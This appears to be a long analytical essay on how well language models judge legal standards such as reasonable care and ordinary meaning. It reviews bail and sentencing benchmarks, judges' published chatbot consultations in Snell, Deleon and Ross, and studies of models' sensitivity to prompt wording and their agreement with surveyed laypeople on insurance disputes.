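This argument assumes that experience explains the difference between the two groups. Federal judges also differ from students in age, workload and how they got their position, and any of these could affect how they treat a sympathetic defendant. The judges' silence about the defendant is also inconclusive, because judges are expected to give legal reasons, and one who thought mercy was right might still have written about precedent.

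For reasonable care, the distinction between sympathy and circumstances matters more. Under the standard, jurors consider how crowded the aisle was and how easily a customer could have seen the milk, but not whether the customer was likable. A model could ignore the customer's likability and still respond properly to the crowding, and Arbel's models did respond to custom and cost. Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments varied such a circumstance within the standard, so their results cannot show whether models miss circumstances that a standard makes relevant.

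### Judges with rules of their own

The argument that judges supply discretion also assumes that their decisions vary because the cases differ. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Manchanda, Chen and colleagues tested this on 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates decided whether people charged mainly with misdemeanors could go free on a personal bond, without paying cash bail.

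For each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues looked for small decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions about things like age and earlier warrants. Many different trees can predict the same decisions almost equally well, so they collected all the good ones. They called a decision unexplainable if every good tree got it wrong. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions were unexplainable. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree at most five questions deep predicted at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

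That figure is less impressive than it looks. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, so always predicting "refuse" would be right 82.5% of the time overall. Leaving out the unexplainable decisions also raises the trees' accuracy, because those are the ones the good trees failed to predict.

Manchanda and colleagues then read the records of a sample of unexplainable decisions. All of them involved a data error, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but the database lacked. Decisions in the last group reflect the kind of individual judgment that a standard calls for, but they would look like noise in a comparison that gave a model only the database.

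Much of the remaining variation came from who was deciding. When a magistrate saw similar cases, they reached the same result 76% of the time, but different magistrates agreed with one another on similar cases only about 55% of the time. Two of them disagreed in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger. A defendant's chances therefore depended partly on the magistrate's personal rule, which is hard to defend as sensitivity to circumstances. Bail hearings are quick and depend largely on predictions about the defendant, so judges may be less formulaic when deciding whether someone took reasonable care. Still, a model that closely matched one of these magistrates would often contradict another.

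Averaging the judges' decisions avoids that problem but creates another. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares models' criminal sentences with the average sentence that judges chose. Every model's sentences were closer to the average than the judges' own were, and the article infers that models can sentence more accurately. But this measure, like the one Harrington and Stillwell used for simulated jurors, gives better scores to answers near the middle, which are more accurate only if the average is the right sentence.

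### Rigid rules and ungrounded discretion

A better test would distinguish a model that ignores the circumstances from one that invents reasons to depart from the law. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, built from 256 real criminal cases in 18 countries, with audio, images and text as evidence. For each case, law professors and practicing lawyers wrote three judgments. The first gives the court's decision, the second applies the matching statute to the facts regardless of the circumstances, and the third argues from the story on legal grounds that the record does not support.

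A model receives the evidence, the candidate statutes and comparable precedents, and must produce the charge, the type of outcome, the sentence and its reasons. Tu and colleagues then find which of the three judgments is closest to the model's. For two judgments with sentences s and s′, the distance is

ρ = λ_d × (1 if the types of outcome differ, otherwise 0) + λ_s × |log(1 + s) − log(1 + s′)| ÷ log(1 + s_max)

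where s_max is the longest sentence in the data and the two λs are weights. The logarithms make the difference between one year and two count for more than the difference between 20 years and 21. When a model's judgment is closest to one of the two failures, it counts as a miss. Polarity shows which way the misses lean:

polarity = (rigid misses − ungrounded misses) ÷ all misses

It runs from −1, when every miss is ungrounded, to +1, when every miss is rigid. The table gives the published percentages as numbers of cases, out of the 128 that Tu and colleagues used for evaluation.

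| Model | Closest to the court | Rigid | Ungrounded | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 | +0.17 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 | +0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 | −0.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 | −0.38 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that the direction of failure changes with scale. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, tend to rely on unsupported grounds, while the commercial models fall back on the statute's default. But the counts do not show that models become more rigid as they improve. No commercial model made more rigid misses than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and three of the four made fewer. The commercial models made fewer errors of both kinds, and their polarity is positive because ungrounded errors fell faster.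 GPT-5.6's high polarity is based on eight cases.

The same study gives some evidence that a model can learn to weigh circumstances from examples. Tu and colleagues built a system around Qwen3.8-27B in which separate agents establish each element of the offense, and another agent then decides the case using notes on what courts have done in comparable circumstances. The number of judgments closest to the court's rose from 70 to 109, and rigid misses fell from 19 to 12. When they removed the notes, the system's misses shifted toward the statutory default.

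JusticeAxis compares only outcomes, so a model that reaches the court's sentence by reciting a statute still gets full credit. Its restriction to criminal law matters more here, because a criminal court starts from a statute that defines the offense and usually limits the punishment, while reasonable care often has no such rule for a model to recite. For a negligence version, lawyers could write one judgment that applies the same cleanup deadline to every spill, another that yields to sympathy for the injured customer, and a third that records the actual verdict.

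### Medical fault and decided tort cases

The most direct comparison on the standard of care comes from medicine. *Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?* compares ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral AI with an expert panel on nine fictional cases of possible malpractice. Each chatbot answered each case five times, and 86 of the 135 answers (64%) reached the same kind of conclusion as the panel.

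Agreement depended heavily on the case. All 15 answers matched the panel on a delayed diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In a case about COVID-19, the panel found a treatment mistake, but all 15 answers found no fault. But 12 of 15 answers were stricter than the panel in a case of brain inflammation, finding fault where the panel found none. The chatbots also disagreed with one another. In a case about an allergy to the antibiotic amoxicillin, the panel found fault, as did all five of ChatGPT's answers and none of Gemini's.

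Each chatbot mostly gave the same answer when asked about the same case again, so the 135 answers provide little more evidence than one answer per chatbot and case would. *Generative artificial intelligence in forensic medicine* notes that opposing experts often differ substantially in malpractice cases, so a different panel might have produced a different score. A chatbot that cannot identify the correct treatment also cannot judge whether a doctor should have given it, so a disagreement with the panel may reflect a gap in medical knowledge rather than a failure to understand reasonable care.

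Several projects use real decisions about torts, the civil wrongs that include negligence, but they often test something other than whether a model would judge conduct careless. Franzone, Sesodia and colleagues (2025), in *AnnoCaseLaw*, had experts mark more than 12,000 passages in 471 US negligence opinions. Models then had to mark the same passages, including those where the court applied the law to the facts. The leading commercial models balanced coverage and precision best on those passages. A model can recognize a court's reasoning, which is useful for legal research, without being able to reach the decision itself.

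*LexChain* (2025) goes further by asking models to reconstruct the chain of reasoning in 45 kinds of Chinese tort case from the facts and claims. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* (2025) describes an entry in a competition to predict tort decisions without seeing the court's ruling. In one of its methods, DeepSeek-V3 assessed groups of arguments separately, and the side that won more groups was predicted to win the case. This is a poor way to judge reasonable care, because one serious and obvious danger can outweigh several good excuses.

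These projects also treat the court's decision as the correct answer. In a Chinese case in *Ready Jurist One* (2025), a court ordered the company that maintained a road to pay 1,040 yuan for a tire repair, and the paper marks GPT-4o's departures from that judgment as errors. That makes sense for an amount that a receipt can prove, but another judge might have disagreed about whether the company looked after the road carefully enough.

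When the injured person was also careless, many courts reduce the damages by that person's share of the fault. Researchers could compare the percentages of fault that courts assign with those a model assigns, but nobody seems to have published a study devoted to this comparison.

### Recall, and the cases that reach a court

When a model agrees with a published decision, it may be recalling that decision from its training data, and removing the names may not prevent this if the facts are distinctive. The same concern arises in medicine, where *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* reports that GPT-4 was significantly worse at diagnosing unpublished cases than published ones.

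Recall probably doesn't explain the war crimes result, because a model that had memorized the judges' behavior would have let sympathy affect its decisions, as they did. Recall more plausibly contributed to the road-accident result, because Klerman and Spamann's article, which explains which state's law was correct, appeared years before GPT-5. It is also more likely in JusticeAxis, which uses real cases whose recordings or footage were already public, than in the medical panel's fictional cases. Tu and colleagues gave the participants aliases and blocked online searches, but neither step removes what a model learned in training.

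Researchers can prevent models from recalling outcomes by asking about undecided cases. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, compared forecasts by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 with the US Supreme Court's decisions in every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual measures overstated their performance. Simple accuracy can mislead because the Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews, so always predicting a reversal would be fairly accurate.

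Even new decisions are an unusual sample of human conduct. A shop that was obviously careless has good reason to settle, and a customer has little reason to sue one that was obviously careful. Suppose, with invented figures, that 900 of 1,000 customers' falls in shops are clear cases that never reach a verdict, while the other 100 go to trial. A model that judged all the clear cases correctly and guessed at random on the rest would agree with the courts in about 50% of decided cases, although it would be right about 95% of all the falls. A benchmark of decided cases would therefore understate how well the model could advise shopkeepers day to day. It would also be a poor measure of how often shops are careless, since the share of customers who win at trial depends on which disputes the parties failed to settle.

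Published opinions narrow the sample further, because many come from appeals, and an appeal court often answers a different question from the jury's. In *Ortega*, for instance, the California Supreme Court decided only that the jury was entitled to find against Kmart, and it might equally have upheld a verdict for Kmart. A researcher who labels the case "negligent" and checks whether a model agrees is therefore comparing the model with twelve jurors.

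## Judges who have put questions of ordinary meaning and common knowledge to chatbots

In three American appeals decided in 2024 and 2025, judges asked chatbots questions and published both the questions and the answers, but none of the answers decided a case. Two of the questions were about the ordinary meaning of words, and the third was about the danger of leaving a dog in a hot car.

### A trampoline and the word "landscaping"

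The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, decided *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* in 2024. James Snell, an Alabama landscaper, had installed a ground-level trampoline in a family's backyard by digging a pit, building retaining walls and topping them with a wooden cap. A few years later, a father sued him, alleging that his daughter had fallen and hit her face on the wood. Snell's insurer refused to defend him because his policy covered only injuries arising from "landscaping," a word it did not define.

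Judge Kevin Newsom wrote a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result, about his attempts to work out what "landscaping" meant. The dictionaries didn't settle it. If landscaping has to be natural, it excludes walkways and lights, and if it has to be decorative, it excludes regrading a yard to keep a basement dry. When he looked at photographs of the trampoline, he felt that it was not landscaping, but he couldn't say why.

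At the judge's suggestion, a clerk asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping." ChatGPT said the word means altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, and gave planting, paths, fences and water features as examples. When asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, it said it can be. Google's Bard said this depends on how broadly one defines the word, and called it a matter of opinion.

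Newsom read both models' answers as indicating that Snell's work "just might be" landscaping, but he did not settle the question himself. He later thought the general question was better, since he wanted to use a model as he would a dictionary, to learn how people use a word before applying it to the facts himself. But the general question left him with much the same problem, because the parties disagreed about whether the policy meant a definition like ChatGPT's, which is broad enough to include a trampoline, or one limited to plants. For reasonable care, a general question would help even less. A model could recite the standard jury instruction, but the hard part is applying it to facts such as spilled milk left for 20 minutes.

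The court never decided what "landscaping" meant. Snell lost because he had stated on his insurance application that he did not build or install recreational or playground equipment, and under Alabama law the application was part of the policy.

Newsom took the models seriously mainly because they learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing, from novels to comment threads. He added that they can use context, cost little and are no more opaque than dictionaries, whose editors also make choices that readers never see. He considered polling ordinary people wildly impractical for courts. He acknowledged that models invent facts, that people with little internet access may be underrepresented in the training data, and that lawyers or judges could shop for a convenient answer. He did not think these problems ruled out using a model alongside dictionaries.

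One of his examples illustrates the second of these problems. He asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan," and it described only a sled, although in parts of the American South the word also means a knitted cap. In a court that covers three southern states, the person who signed the contract may use words differently from the speakers whose usage the model reflects. The later stage of training also rewards answers that people prefer, so a chatbot's definition is not simply a summary of how people use a word.

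### Thirty definitions of "physically restrained"

Newsom returned to the subject in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Deleon* (2024). Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier across a shop counter, taken the money and left within about a minute, apparently without touching the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines prescribe a harsher sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. The court's earlier decisions had applied that provision whenever a victim had no choice but to comply, so the panel had to uphold the increase, though all three judges thought those decisions were wrong.

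Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase "physically restrained," so he asked ChatGPT and Claude for its ordinary meaning. When he asked Claude again, the answer was shorter and gave fewer examples, which unsettled him. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, in a new chat each time. The 30 answers differed in length and detail but agreed that physical restraint involves bodily contact or an object or barrier, such as handcuffs or a locked room. Judge Robin Rosenbaum had reached a similar meaning by looking up the two words separately. Deleon should have won on that meaning, but he lost because the court followed precedent.

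Newsom came to see the variation as an advantage. Chatbots are designed to choose their words partly at random, and he reasoned that people stopped in the street would also phrase their definitions differently while agreeing on a common core. But 30 answers from three models are no substitute for answers from 30 people, and the differences he found were mostly in phrasing. He did not ask whether a gunman who never touches a cashier has physically restrained the cashier. American appeals courts were divided on that question, and ordinary people may be too.

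Small differences between answers can matter in such borderline cases. One of Claude's answers listed blocking someone's path as a form of physical restraint. Rosenbaum cited two decisions by other appeals courts, one in which an armed robber blocked a victim's path and another in which an armed robber blocked the doors of a bank. In a case like those, that answer could give a judge more support for the longer sentence than one that mentioned only handcuffs and straps.

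### A dog in a hot car

*Ross v. United States* (D.C. Court of Appeals, 2025) involved a question about danger rather than the meaning of words. Niya Ross left her dog Cinnamon in a parked car for about an hour and 20 minutes on a 98°F (37°C) day, with the windows open a few inches. Firefighters freed the dog before she returned. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty, but the appeals court reversed the conviction 2–1. Nobody had measured the temperature inside the car, and an animal control officer had testified that Cinnamon looked fine. The government argued that everyone knows a dog would suffer in those conditions, but the majority held that common knowledge could not replace the missing evidence.

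Judge Joshua Deahl, who dissented, asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car under those conditions, giving the time, the temperature and the position of the windows. It answered that this is very harmful. For comparison, he asked about leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F (−4°C), the facts of a 1970 case in which the court had reversed a conviction, and ChatGPT answered that it depended on the dog's health, coat and shelter. Deahl thought the two answers matched his common sense and supported upholding Ross's conviction.

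The majority replied with its own test, based on an earlier case in which the court had found too little evidence that a stolen ten-year-old Dodge was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT estimated that such a car was worth $3,000 to $5,000. Deahl then asked whether the car was worth more than $1,000 beyond a reasonable doubt, and ChatGPT answered that it probably was, but that certainty depended on factors such as mileage and condition. His rewording was fair, because estimating a car's value is different from being certain that it exceeds a given amount. But someone who had asked only the majority's question would have misjudged what the evidence could prove.

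Deahl's questions are closer to the reasonable person standard than Newsom's, because the danger of a hot car bears on what an ordinary person would foresee, while the meaning of "landscaping" depends on how people use the word. Jurors in negligence cases regularly rely on such knowledge of everyday dangers. According to *D.C. Appeals Court* (2025), a report by the legal news service Mealey's, a court in the District of Columbia held that jurors could use their everyday experience, without needing an expert, to decide whether a janitorial company had given reasonable warning of a wet floor.

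The prosecution in Ross's case had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that she was at least aware of a strong likelihood of harm. In a negligence case, the question would instead be whether a reasonable owner would have recognized the danger.

Deahl also asked ChatGPT whether the practice is harmful, not whether people know that it is. He conceded that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, since it could also tell him that the 41st element is niobium, but argued that a claim is somewhat more likely to be common knowledge if it is true and much less likely if it is false. To learn what ordinary people know, he would have needed to ask how many adults know about the danger and check the answer against a survey.

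His question also left out facts the majority considered important, including the shade it thought the car had been parked in and the dog's apparent good health after more than half an hour. The 1970 case required evidence about "this dog on this occasion," but ChatGPT's answer was about dogs in general.

### Agreement with the judge

These opinions are good evidence of how judges on two courts publicly used chatbots, but they don't show whether the chatbots' answers were accurate. Nobody asked Alabama policyholders what they call landscaping, or Washington residents what they know about hot cars. Researchers have measured accuracy and prompt sensitivity separately.

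Newsom and Deahl both judged the chatbots' answers partly by whether they matched their own beliefs. Newsom recognized the danger of accepting an answer just because he liked it, and he asked further questions in both of his cases to guard against it. The clearest conflict was in *Snell*, where his impression from the photographs was that the trampoline was not landscaping, but ChatGPT answered that it could be. The court decided the case on other grounds, so he never had to choose between his impression and ChatGPT's answer.

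We know about these consultations only because the judges disclosed them, and a judge who relied heavily on a chatbot might be less inclined to mention it. Others have followed Newsom in being open, and Deahl cited Newsom's opinion in *Snell* for a fuller discussion. *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, a bar journal article, describes that concurrence as remarkable and the models as useful, though subject to error and bias.

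### The Pepsi jet and supervised use

Arbel would make such consultations a recognized procedure. He would rely on models most where a legal test depends on what people actually believe, as when a court decides whether an advertisement misleads a reasonable consumer. In negligence cases, which also involve what people ought to do, he would use a model only for the factual part. Where a test depends mainly on values, he would use models to expose judges who present a value judgment as a report of what ordinary people think.

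Arbel's main example is *Leonard v. PepsiCo*, the case about a fighter jet in a television commercial. The jet cost about $23 million, and the boy who lands it at school in the commercial says it "sure beats the bus." Arbel suggests that, before ruling that no reasonable person would have seen a serious offer, a judge in Judge Wood's position ask models to answer as the teenagers Pepsi was addressing. He imagines an opinion in which the judge reports that 68% of teenagers would see an offer (an invented figure) and explains giving that result little weight.

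The case is a poor test of the method because the ruling could be in a model's training data. Arbel cites a survey that found the case in eight of 15 contracts textbooks. A model's answers may also be more uniform than people's, so 20 sessions that all produced the answer that the commercial was a joke could mask a sizable minority of teenagers who took it seriously.

A model could also err in the other direction. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) suggested that many of the best models of the time might take the commercial literally. A judge who got a literal reading from a model could not tell whether teenagers misunderstood the commercial or only the model did.

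To guard against such errors, Arbel would require judges to disclose the model, the prompt and any persona they used. Both sides could then challenge those choices, propose other wordings and try other models. He suggests building on Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs court-appointed experts, and treating a model's answer as something like a survey rather than proof. For high-stakes questions, he would still check the answer against surveys or focus groups.

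### Whether a party can test the answer

The judges in the three appeals published their prompts, but none of the opinions mentions giving the parties a chance to respond before the decision. Others can at least repeat the questions, though not always with the same model. For example, Google had already replaced Bard with Gemini when the court issued *Snell*.

How serious this is depends on the type of question. Judges look up words in dictionaries without asking the parties, and using a chatbot in the same way is not obviously less fair. But parties normally have to prove disputed facts with evidence that the other side can contest. The trial record in *Ross* included a National Weather Service printout of the day's temperature, but not ChatGPT's statement that a car can pass 120°F (49°C) within minutes on such a day, and no witness had to defend that statement. The majority noted that a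 challenge at trial might have discredited the websites it had consulted itself. Whether someone took reasonable care is usually a question for the jury, so an answer that a judge obtains in chambers is harder to defend on that question than on the meaning of a word.

Rule 706 would improve the timing, because it entitles the parties to learn what a court's expert has found and to cross-examine the expert. Cross-examining a model is less useful, since its explanation may not reveal what produced its answer. A party can cheaply try other prompts, but that shows only whether the answer is stable. Showing that it is wrong may require a survey of real people, an expense Arbel hopes poorer litigants can avoid by using models. The party with less money could therefore find it harder to rebut a mistaken answer.

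Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, object that relying on models transfers power over the meaning of contested terms from publicly accountable people to the companies that design the models. They say an institution's interpretation usually has an identifiable author, reasons that others can trace and a route for appeal, which a model's answer typically lacks. Newsom would reply that private companies publish dictionaries too. A judge who uses a dictionary or a model still has to sign the opinion and defend it. The objection is stronger if judges defer to the model instead of giving their own reasons.

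Confidentiality is another difficulty. Judge John Howard, who joined the majority in *Ross*, warned that a judge who uploads briefs or draft reasoning to a public chatbot could reveal who is deciding a case, or how, before the court announces it. He approved of Deahl's question partly because it was too general to give anything away. But the facts that would identify a case are often the ones on which reasonableness depends, so leaving them out makes the chatbot's answer less informative about that case. Howard noted that AI companies had begun to announce more secure tools for government, which might let judges include those facts.

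## Tests of models on ordinary meaning: stability and agreement with survey respondents

Judge Newsom consulted chatbots because he thought that models trained on vast amounts of everyday writing could show how ordinary people use words. Arbel and David Hoffman, another contracts scholar, had similarly argued in *Generative Interpretation* (2024) that courts could use models to work out what a contract's words would mean to ordinary readers. They thought the method did not have to be perfectly accurate as long as it was harder to misuse than the tools judges already had.

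This claim could fail in two ways. A model's answer might change when someone rewords the question, which would let a party keep rewording until it got the answer it wanted. Or the model's answers might stay the same across wordings but differ from those of ordinary people. Researchers have tested for both failures, mostly with contract disputes.

### A bathtub full of paint

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such test. It reuses a 2023 survey in which Brandon Waldon and colleagues invented 138 short disputes modeled on real insurance policies. More than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States took part, and about 30 of them judged whether the policy covered the claim in each dispute. They could also answer "can't decide".

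In one dispute, Belinda's home insurance covers "Escape of Water," which the policy defines as damage from water that flows suddenly and unexpectedly from an "internal source," such as a burst pipe or a broken appliance. Belinda, a sculptor, fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and the paint seeps through the floor and damages her walls. Only 17% of respondents thought the policy covered the damage.

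Purushothama and colleagues put the disputes to 15 models. They did not let the models reason or explain. Instead, they recorded the probability each model gave to "yes" and to "no" as the first word of its answer, and subtracted one from the other:

Δ = p(covered) − p(not covered)

Δ runs from −1, when the model is certain to answer "not covered," to +1, when it is certain to answer "covered." For Belinda's claim, GPT-4's Δ was 0.85, so it strongly favored "covered," the answer that only one in six people gave.

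But GPT-4 may have been answering a different question. The survey asked people whether the policy covered the claim. The prompt told the models to consider "just how 'internal source' would be understood by ordinary speakers of English" and then asked whether Belinda was covered. A bathtub is inside the house, so "covered" is a sensible answer if "internal source" is the only issue. People probably said no because paint is not water. Every prompt singled out a word or phrase like this, so some of the disagreement between models and people may come from the prompts. Giving the models the survey's own question would show how much of it does.

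### Nine ways to ask

Purushothama and colleagues asked about each dispute in nine ways, which the table adapts to Belinda's case. The last column gives the share of cases, across all models and disputes, in which a wording produced the opposite of the verdict the same model gave under most wordings. These shares are calculated from the published counts.

| Wording | Answer that means "covered" | Went against the model's usual verdict |
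|---|---|---|
| Is Belinda covered, yes or no? | Yes | 9% |
| Is Belinda covered, no or yes? | Yes | 13% |
| Is Belinda not covered? | No | 24% |
| Do you agree that Belinda is covered? | Yes | 24% |
| Choose A (not covered) or B (covered) | B | 24% |
| Choose A (covered) or B (not covered) | A | 39% |
| Do you disagree that Belinda is not covered? | Yes | 44% |
| Do you agree that Belinda is not covered? | No | 50% |
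| Do you disagree that Belinda is covered? | No | 61% |

Testing 15 models on 138 disputes gave 2,070 model-dispute pairs. All nine wordings produced the same verdict in only nine of these pairs. If each answer had been a coin toss, about eight pairs would have been unanimous.

The models were not answering at random, though. A model that said "yes" to every yes-or-no question and always chose option A would split five to four on every dispute. The smallest Llama model with instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) split five to four on 129 of the 138. Asked the plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 models, which Purushothama and colleagues compare to stopped clocks, gave the same verdict on at least 127 disputes, and three of those gave it on all 138.

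Some of the wordings would confuse people too. "Do you disagree that Belinda is not covered?" takes a moment to understand, and it changed GPT-4's probabilities the most. In everyday English, "no" in reply to "Is Belinda not covered?" often means that she isn't, but the study counts it as "covered." Waldon's respondents saw only one wording, so nobody knows how often the other eight would have changed their answers. Without that human baseline, the test shows that the models are sensitive to wording, but it doesn't show that they are more sensitive than people.

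The total of nine unanimous pairs also obscures how much steadier GPT-4 was than most of the other models. It gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings on 125 of the 138 disputes, compared with about 25 expected from coin tosses. When the four wordings that caused the most trouble across all the models are excluded, its verdicts were unanimous on 92 disputes. In the other 46, a third of the total, at least one of the five remaining wordings changed the outcome, though all five were fairly simple.

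Consistent answers are not necessarily good ones. The smallest Llama model without instruction tuning gave the same answer to all five wordings in 109 disputes, more than GPT-4 did. But it had answered "covered" to the plain question every time, so its consistency had little to do with the disputes.

### Old models, chosen on purpose

The test used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models. The open-weight models had at most 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and little or no training beyond the first stage, text prediction. Purushothama and colleagues chose them because Newsom's argument relies on the amount of text that models learn from, and they wanted to see how well models perform with that training alone. Their results are therefore better evidence against that argument than against the chatbots a judge would use now. The researchers acknowledge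 that models that reason before answering might do better.

Purushothama and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, who collected new human judgments on similar disputes and tested GPT-5. When GPT-5 reasoned first, rewording had relatively little effect on its answers, but they still did not correlate well with people's. Newer models may therefore be harder to manipulate by rewording but not much better as guides to what ordinary people think.

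The study also shows how much a developer's later training can change a model's answers. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters judged 80 of the 138 claims covered before instruction tuning and none of them covered afterwards. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that private interests shape language models and make them unreliable judges of language. Nothing suggests that Meta, Llama's developer, meant to favor insurers. But if training for an unrelated purpose can reverse a model's answers on 80 claims, those answers don't simply reflect how the public uses words.

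### How well GPT-4 predicted people's answers

To measure agreement, Purushothama and colleagues drew the straight line that best predicts the share of people who answered "covered" from a model's Δ. They report R², the proportion of the variation in people's answers that the line accounts for. If h is the actual share for a dispute, ĥ the share the line predicts and h̄ the average share across disputes, then

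R² = 1 − Σ(h − ĥ)² ÷ Σ(h − h̄)²

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the line does no better than guessing the average share every time. With each model's best wording, R² was 0.60 for GPT-4, 0.52 for the largest instruction-tuned Llama model, and at most 0.27 for the rest.

GPT-4's line is approximately

ĥ = 0.5 + 0.26 × (Δ + 0.25)

For Belinda's claim, the line predicts that 79% of people would answer "covered," which is 62 percentage points too high. It also shows that GPT-4 tends to overstate how much people agree. When GPT-4 is certain of "covered," the line predicts that a little over 80% of people will give that answer, and when GPT-4 is certain of "not covered," it predicts that about 30% will still answer "covered." Waldon and colleagues found in 2023 that an earlier OpenAI model, InstructGPT, also predicted too much consensus, although showing it a few example answers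 reduced the problem.

GPT-4's line also correctly predicted which side the majority took in about 115 of the 138 disputes (83%). Always answering "covered" would have been right in 84 (61%).

The 83% is somewhat inflated because Purushothama and colleagues used the human answers to choose both the best wording for each model and the cutoff between the two verdicts. GPT-4's cutoff was −0.25, so an answer that leaned slightly toward "not covered" counted as "covered." A judge who typed the question into a chatbot would see only the word "no" and would not know to correct for this. All mistakes also count equally in the figure, although an error on a dispute that splits people evenly is much easier to excuse than the error on the Belinda dispute, where people largely agreed.

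Purushothama and colleagues conclude that a tool that is wrong about one time in six defeats its purpose. Eric Martínez drew a more favorable conclusion from similar numbers in *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025). By their account, he used questions of ordinary meaning that American courts had already decided and surveyed judges and lawyers as well as laypeople. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those with a clear lay majority. Martínez concluded that models can track the consensus at least as reliably as courts do.

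The two studies differ more over what to compare GPT-4 with than over how accurate it is. If courts misjudge ordinary meaning more than one time in six, a judge might do better with the model than without it. That depends on whether judges can tell when the model is wrong, and its confident answer about Belinda's paint would have given them no sign of the error.

### Two thousand paraphrases

For *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi had Claude 3.5 paraphrase each of the five contract disputes from *Generative Interpretation* 2,000 times. For each paraphrase, he measured how a model divided its probability between the two possible answers. Purushothama and colleagues report that he found the results varied considerably with the wording of the prompt, across models, training methods and ways of reading the output. They add that some of his paraphrases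 changed the wording substantially, so part of the variation may reflect changes in meaning.

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, reply that Choi should have measured changes in the model's verdict, not shifts in probability, since a shift from 95% to 75% leaves the verdict unchanged. They used his published figures to estimate how often GPT-4.1's verdict would flip across the paraphrases of each dispute. The estimates were at most 1.8% and 3.0% in two disputes, 2% to 9% in a third, and 28% to 52% and 31% to 47% in the other two.

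The exact wording hardly mattered in three disputes but nearly decided the outcome in the other two. Arbel and Hoffman stress that all five come from the most contested questions that reach appeal courts, and easier questions would presumably produce fewer flips. But judges have little reason to consult a model about easy questions, and Newsom turned to one after finding dictionaries unhelpful.

A judge could find out which kind of dispute a case presents, at little expense, by running a hundred paraphrases and counting the verdicts. Arbel and Hoffman make the related point that a model's uncertainty, unlike a person's intuition, can at least be measured. But the result depends on the method. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that in one of Choi's disputes, the verdict flips in at least 28% of paraphrases when read from the probability of the model's first word, but in at most 3.5% under Choi's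 other measure of the model's confidence. They treat this conflict as a reason to doubt Choi's results, but it is equally a problem for a judge, who would have to decide which measure to believe.

Arbel and Hoffman also object that the probability a model gives to the first word of an answer often does not match the answer it then writes. Purushothama and colleagues, who also relied on that probability, checked it against the full answers of one large Llama model and found that the two agreed about 97% of the time. But that model had no instruction tuning, and the mismatch Arbel and Hoffman cite was found in instruction-tuned models.

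### Whether one person is a fair comparison

Arbel and Hoffman also defend the models' accuracy. In another part of his study, Choi asked people and models about contested classifications, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculate from his replication data that a typical respondent's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the human average. The models' answers were about as far away, at 19.7 points for GPT-4.1, 22.9 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 24.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

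The figures for the models are in Choi's article, but Arbel and Hoffman have not published how they calculated the human figure. If that figure is right, their numbers support the conclusion that models miss the average by about as much as a typical person does. The article's main text makes a stronger claim, that the models' differences across similar wordings were smaller than the differences Choi found among people. The numbers do not support that claim, because distance from the human average does not measure the effect of wording. A model could give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase.

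A typical respondent is also a very easy standard to meet on questions that divide people this much. Suppose the human average on the taco question is 50 out of 100. Someone who picked a number from 0 to 100 at random would miss it by 25 points on average, only slightly more than the typical respondent does. If the averages for different questions were spread evenly from 20 to 80, someone who always answered 50 would miss by only 15 points on average, less than any of the three models did.

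A survey does much better than any one of its respondents because their errors partly cancel out. If one person typically misses by 22 points, the average answer of n people misses by roughly

22 ÷ √n

That is 11 points for four people and about 2 for the 100 speakers whom Chief Justice Roberts suggested polling. Asking one model 100 times helps much less, because most of its error is the same each time. By this measure, four people picked at random would be a better guide to ordinary opinion than any of the models.

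The same caution applies to GPT-4's 83% on the insurance disputes. If 75% of respondents held the majority view on a typical dispute, a randomly chosen respondent would agree with it 75% of the time. GPT-4 could therefore identify the majority view more often than a typical respondent but much less often than a small poll.

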